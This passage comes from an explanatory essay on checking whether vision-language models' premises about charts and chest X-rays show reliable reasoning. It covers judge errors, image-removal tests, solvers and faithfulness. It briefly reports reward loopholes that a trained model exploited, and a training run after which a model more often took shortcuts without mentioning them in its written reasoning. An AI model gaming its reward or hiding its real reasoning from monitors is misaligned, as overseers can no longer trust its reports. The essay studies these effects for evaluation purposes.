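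Fixed rules can have loopholes too, as in the part of SEVA's reward for diagnosing errors. If the document doesn't support the claim, the model gets 1 for naming any error from a list and suggesting any correction of at least ten characters. If the document does support it, the model gets 1 for reporting no error but still gets 0.3 for reporting one. When half the claims are supported, always reporting an error earns 0.65 on average, while never reporting one earns 0.5.

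The trained model did become more likely to judge claims unsupported. Its accuracy on unsupported claims rose from 61.5 to 74.6 percent, but its accuracy on supported ones fell from 68.2 to 64.1 percent. Yuan and colleagues trace this bias to the same part of the reward and leave correcting it to future work.

The least favourable pairing in the study by Uscidda and colleagues has the clearest experimental support of the countermeasures described here. It removes most of the reward for guessing, and it beat both alternatives on the same data. But it protects only against inconsistent answers, so it doesn't help when a judge consistently misses the same kind of error.

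Using a different judge for evaluation than for training would reveal some of these problems. Liu and colleagues tracked the progress of their image generators with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to prepare the training data. If Just and colleagues had checked the reasoning with a second model, it would be clearer how much of the drop in faulty reasoning was real.

For charts with a complete record, a program can check the premises without a judge, so fluent wording can't earn extra reward. The model could still leave out difficult premises, or learn to write acceptable reasons that differ from its real ones.

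## Whether passing every premise shows that the reasoning is reliable

Suppose a model answers that the most seeds germinated at 20 °C, and every premise in the chain for that answer passes. It is tempting to conclude that the model's reasoning is reliable, so that it will answer similar questions about other charts correctly for the same reasons. That conclusion needs five assumptions:

1. The premises cover everything the answer depends on.
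2. The verdicts on the premises are correct.
3. The judge used the image and not the wording.
4. The premises together entail the answer.
5. The model's answer came from these premises.

### What the premises leave out

The eight premises about the seed chart cover its type, its axis, its four bars and their heights, and which bar is highest, but not how many seeds were sown at each temperature. The question asks where the most seeds germinated, and the chart shows only percentages. If the experimenters sowed 50 seeds at 20 °C and 200 at 15 °C, then 36 germinated at 20 °C and 120 at 15 °C, so the right answer is 15 °C. Answering "20 °C" assumes that the numbers sown were roughly equal, which the chart doesn't show.

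People make this assumption without noticing, so template writers and models are unlikely to state it. An audit for omitted visual claims, like Wang and colleagues', would also miss it because it isn't a claim about the image.

Omissions do more harm when a system treats any finding that a report doesn't mention as absent. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, which checks chest X-ray reports written by models. Radiologists follow the same convention. Suppose an X-ray shows signs of fluid around a lung, and the model's report mentions neither the signs nor the fluid. Everything in the report can then pass, and the system classes the missing diagnosis as "correctly excluded".

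One can test coverage by giving the premises to a reader who can't see the image and asking for the answer. The sub-questions that Selvaraju and colleagues collected did well on such a test. But the test only finds gaps that the reader notices. It would reveal a missing bar height, but not the assumption about the number of seeds, because the reader would probably assume the same thing.

A better remedy for charts is to have an expert list the background assumptions for each question template once and add them to every chain. Most charts will satisfy these assumptions, so leaving them out causes errors only occasionally.

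### Wrong verdicts

If the model and the verifier both misread the seed chart's axis as starting at zero, the model will write "the bar for 20 °C stands at 64 percent" and the verifier will accept it. Such shared errors were common in the study by Jin and colleagues, where models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers.

How much a pass tells us depends on how often the verifier accepts false premises. Take 100 chains of eight premises, and suppose that 20 of the chains contain one false premise. The verifier accepts 95 percent of true premises and 30 percent of false ones, and its errors are independent. The expected numbers of chains that pass are:

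all premises true: 80 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 53.1

one premise false: 20 × 0.95⁷ × 0.30 ≈ 4.2

About 7 percent of the chains that pass contain a false premise, down from 20 percent before the check. If the verifier accepts 71 percent of false premises instead, that share rises to 16 percent, so a pass is very weak evidence that all the premises are true.

In a labelled dataset, the verdicts depend on the labels, which can also be wrong. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and answers about 540 images, and then had people review the answers. The reviewers corrected 42.8 percent of the answers in the set that Gemini wrote from the images alone, and between 11.7 and 21.9 percent in each of the three sets that it wrote with the help of existing questions or sub-questions. These questions were deliberately hard. A model should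 make fewer mistakes when labelling a premise about one bar, but a dataset builder can't assume that it will.

The verdicts are most trustworthy when a program checks each premise against a complete record of the chart. The remaining errors come from the annotations and templates. For a new chart without a record, people can measure the verifier's error rates on a sample and use them in the calculation above.

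### Judging without the image

A judge can also reach the right verdict without using the image, for instance when the false premise is absurd. Singla and colleagues tested for this by taking the images away from six open models. The models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the images and 5 to 9 percent without them. On Gemini's harder questions, they scored 1.5 to 9.4 percent without the images.

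Those questions clearly require the image, but premises about the same images might not. The questions are open-ended, which makes them much harder to guess than true/false premises. Suppose a model can't see the seed chart and knows only that the highest bar is from 60 to 89 percent. If it has to name the height in whole percentage points, it will be right about one time in 30. But it can reject every distractor that puts the height at 20 percent. The test therefore has to use the premises themselves.

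Results also vary a lot between benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the RealCQA-V2 team) cites a study of three benchmarks by Asadi and colleagues. In that study, at least one leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without an image. Singla and colleagues tested only open models, partly because of the cost of commercial ones.

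Accuracy without the image is an average, so it doesn't show which answers relied on the image. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, examine each answer separately. They asked four open models yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether one object is above another. They then measured how strongly each model preferred its answer with the photograph, with a plain grey image and with no image at all. If r is the difference in log probability between the answer the model gave and the opposite answer, the gain from the photograph is:

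gain = r(photograph) − max(r(no image), r(grey image))

An answer earns credit if the gain is above zero. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes", and r is 2.0 with the photograph, 2.3 with no image and 1.5 with the grey image. The gain is −0.3, so this correct answer earns no credit.

Depending on the model and the dataset, between 12.73 and 26.25 percent of all answers were correct but earned no credit. On the GSR-COCO dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.91 percent of the questions correctly, but only 78.18 percent of its answers were both correct and credited.

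A model can earn credit without using the relevant part of the photograph. Liu and colleagues also replaced each photograph with one from another question, keeping the model's original answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correct and credited answers fell from 78.18 percent to 39.32 percent, so about half of its credit didn't depend on having the right photograph. LLaVA-OneVision did much better by this measure on the other dataset, where its rate fell from 51.56 percent to 3.76 percent.

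The best objection to tests that remove the image is that a model can use an image it doesn't need. If the text supports the right answer, removing the image may not weaken the model's preference for that answer, even though a different image would have changed it. Liu and colleagues tested this with simple drawn scenes, each with a written note. When the drawing and the note supported the same answer, the models were correct 1,510 times, and 682 of those answers earned no credit.

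The researchers then reversed the relation in the drawing and left the note alone. The model's preference shifted in the right direction in 91.06 percent of cases, and its answer changed in 32.11 percent. Two of the four models account for 636 of the 682 cases, so the percentages mostly describe those two. Still, the lack of credit didn't mean that the models had ignored the drawing.

### Blank and wrong images

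Another test is to show the model an image that can't be used to answer the question. Ahmed and colleagues used blank images, wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and wrong images of a different kind. The model should decline to answer in all three cases. Ten models answered as if the image supported the question 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the time. After training on examples of all three cases, the range was 2.9 to 18.1 percent.

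The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs.

| Image shown | Answered as if supported, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, of a different kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest. They are the visual counterpart of matched distractors, since the model has to examine the details to notice the error. The training also made the model decline more often when the image was right, in 14.8 percent of cases instead of 2.6 percent.

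A language model graded the responses, and people checked 420 of its verdicts. The model missed few unsupported answers, but only about 60 percent of those it flagged were unsupported, so all of these rates are probably too high.

Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little to prevent this. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H be the average uncertainty that remains. The lowest loss a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with it by:

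I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

If the question nearly gives away the answer, this difference is close to zero and the model gains little by looking at the image. The formula also shows how much matched distractors help. The corresponding difference for premises is 0.56 when their wording is uninformative, as calculated earlier, and zero when the wording gives away every label.

But training on good distractors doesn't teach a model to detect that it has the wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset with false premises about the right image. In cases where the model should have declined, it answered as if the image supported the question 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent before this training. A model trained on the blank and wrong images did so 6.1 percent of the time.

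A tester can check whether a judge uses the image by keeping the premise and changing the chart, as in the paired clipart scenes described earlier. For example, "the bar for 20 °C stands at 72" is true of the seed chart but false of a copy where that bar stands at 64.

### From premises to answer

The answer also has to follow from the premises. Suppose the question is which temperature is best for germination. All eight premises about the seed chart are true, but "20 °C" doesn't follow, because the experiment included only four temperatures and 22 °C might be better.

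In RealCQA-V2, the answer often follows trivially because the last premise states it. For example, the chain about eye injuries ends with the premise that the value for August is less than the value for May, which is the answer to the question. The earlier premises establish that the chart has a line for all sectors with values for both months, but not what those values are, so they don't entail the answer. Passing the whole chain therefore gives no more logical support for the answer than passing the last premise alone, although the earlier premises do test whether the model can read the chart's layout.

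Having the answers to the sub-questions behind a harder question doesn't guarantee a right answer to it either. When Singla and colleagues gave models these sub-questions and their answers, accuracy on the harder question rose from 53.3 to 77.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 29.8 to 41.4 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B. The remaining errors could come from combining the facts badly, or from facts that aren't enough to answer the question.

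For many chart questions, a short program can check whether the answer follows from the premises. Given the heights of all four bars, it can calculate which is highest or how much two of them differ in height. When the rules are more complicated, a logic solver can do this.

### A solver for chest X-ray reports

Singh and colleagues use a solver to check whether a model's diagnoses follow from what it says it saw. A chest X-ray report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression section, which gives the diagnoses. The check works as follows:

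1. A vision-language model writes both sections.
2. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, turns the findings into a list of simple statements, each marked true or false.
3. A program adds medical rules, which GPT-5.2 drafted from clinical guidelines and clinicians corrected.
4. A solver called Z3 looks for a way to make the findings and the rules true but a given diagnosis false. If there is none, the diagnosis follows.

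For example, the costophrenic angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and it looks blunted when there is fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion. Let b stand for a blunted angle and e for an effusion. If the findings include b and the rules include b ⇒ e, then Z3 finds that these three statements can't all be true:

b, b ⇒ e, ¬e

This proves that the diagnosis of effusion follows from the reported findings, but not that the patient has an effusion. If the model reports a blunted angle on a healthy X-ray, Z3 will still prove the false diagnosis. If a model misreads two bars on the seed chart as 64 and 40 percent, a solver can prove that they are 24 points apart, although the true difference is 12.

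Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the findings are accurate, the translation into logic is faithful and the rules are right. They leave checking the findings to a radiologist. Experts found no errors in the 100 translations they checked. That is encouraging, but if 3 percent of all translations were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20.

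They tested seven models on five collections of X-rays. Soundness is the share of a model's stated diagnoses that follow from its findings, and completeness is the share of the diagnoses that follow from its findings that it states. By these definitions, soundness should equal precision and completeness should equal recall, because the comparison is with the same set of diagnoses. The published figures are very different:

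| Model | Soundness (%) | Precision (%) | Completeness (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.43 | 94.36 | 87.35 | 42.79 |
| MedGemma-27B | 98.11 | 78.50 | 97.21 | 71.13 |
| Lingshu-7B | 95.62 | 53.40 | 91.03 | 35.88 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 95.55 | 47.49 | 83.87 | 19.97 |

One possible explanation is that a report with nothing to check counts as perfectly sound and complete, which would raise both averages. If so, precision and recall are the better guide, and more than half of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B's diagnoses didn't follow from its own findings.

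Singh and colleagues also removed every diagnosis that didn't follow from the model's written findings, using two collections where the true diagnoses are known. Precision rose for all seven models, by 0.2 to 17.8 points. Recall fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points because some removed diagnoses were right even though the findings didn't support them. The model may have seen a sign in the X-ray without writing it down, or guessed correctly.

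### Answers that come from somewhere else

Stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced the answer. A model that answers "20 °C" from gardening text in its training data, without reading the chart, may still judge all eight premises correctly because it can read the chart when asked about them.

A RealCQA-V2 score can't rule this out, because it measures only whether the model could have reasoned this way.

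Premises taken from the model's own written reasoning are closer to its answer, but they may not be its real reasons, and training can make the two differ more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. After the penalty, the share of the model's shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Rewarding a model for writing premises that pass could have a similar effect, because that reward also depends on what the model writes.

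### Changing the evidence for one premise

To find out whether an answer depends on a premise, one can change the part of the image that makes the premise true. Suppose the seed chart comes from a published paper that a model may have seen in training, and the model correctly answers that 20 °C and 15 °C are 12 points apart. A test could go like this:

1. Redraw the chart with the bar for 15 °C at 50 percent instead of 60, and leave everything else alone. The right answer is now 22.
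2. In a new prompt, ask the same question about the altered chart.
3. In another new prompt, ask whether the bar for 15 °C stands at 50 percent.
4. As a control, change only the bar for 10 °C. The answer should still be 12.

The answer to the question has to differ between the two charts. Asking for the highest bar's value would be useless here, because it is 20 °C on both. Any number printed above the changed bar has to change too, or the model can still read the old value.

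| Judges the new height correctly | Answer for the altered chart | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22 | The answer depends on that bar |
| Yes | 12 | The answer came from somewhere else, such as memory |
| No | 12 | The model didn't see the change |
| No | 22 | The model used the bar, but the premise check missed this |

A premise test alone can't detect the case in the second row. Establishing it requires many altered charts and repeated answers, because a model may misread a bar in one prompt but not in another.

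A model can also depend partly on a premise even when changing the premise doesn't change its answer. In the drawn scenes Liu and colleagues used, reversing the relation usually shifted the model's preference but changed its answer only about a third of the time. Where a model's probabilities are available, they are worth recording along with its answer.

Even a clear result shows only that the answer depends on the bar. The model might write "the bar for 15 °C stands at 50" but get its answer by comparing the two bars directly, and it would answer 22 either way. To test whether the model uses the written premise, we can keep the chart unchanged, replace "60" with "50" in the model's reasoning, and have it continue from there. If it now answers 22, the answer depends on the written premise. If it still answers 12, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have looked at the chart again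 and corrected the error, as a good model should. Liu and colleagues also note that their audit measures how a model behaves and doesn't identify the process inside it.

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by computing the answer from the premises. A model reads the four heights, a verifier checks them, and a program finds the highest or subtracts one from another. The answer then depends on the stated heights, and it follows from them if the program fits the question. This works only for questions that someone has written a program for, and the heights can still be wrong.

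### When only some of the assumptions hold

If the verdicts are correct and the premises entail the answer, the answer is right, however the model produced it. That may be enough for someone who needs one number from one chart, but it gives little reason to trust the model on the next chart, where the gardening text it memorized may not apply.

A model can pass every premise even when its answer doesn't follow from them or was reached some other way. If the verdicts are correct and the judge used the image, the pass is still good evidence that the model can read the parts of the chart that the premises mention. A developer could then use the model to extract values and leave the reasoning to a program.

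If the judge relied on the wording, even a perfect score may not carry over to premises written by other people. If the premises omit an assumption, the model may reason well whenever that assumption happens to be true and fail without warning when it isn't.

Learning from a failed premise requires far fewer assumptions than learning from a full set of passes. If a premise is clear and correctly labelled, a wrong verdict on it is the model's error, whether or not the other premises cover everything or entail the answer. For example, a model that rejects the true premise "the axis starts at 40 percent" has misjudged the axis, even if its answer of 20 °C is correct. The error may not explain a wrong answer, which could have another cause, but the developer knows what to examine.

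Without labels, a premise that fails may be the verifier's mistake. The 100 chains in the earlier example contain 800 premises, 20 of them false. The verifier rejects 14 of the false premises but also 39 of the 780 true ones, so only about a quarter of its rejections are real errors. Still, a person who checks the 53 rejected premises against the charts will find 14 of the 20 false ones without reading the other 747.

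One misreading can cause several failures in a chain, so it makes sense to look first at the premise the others depend on, such as where the axis starts.
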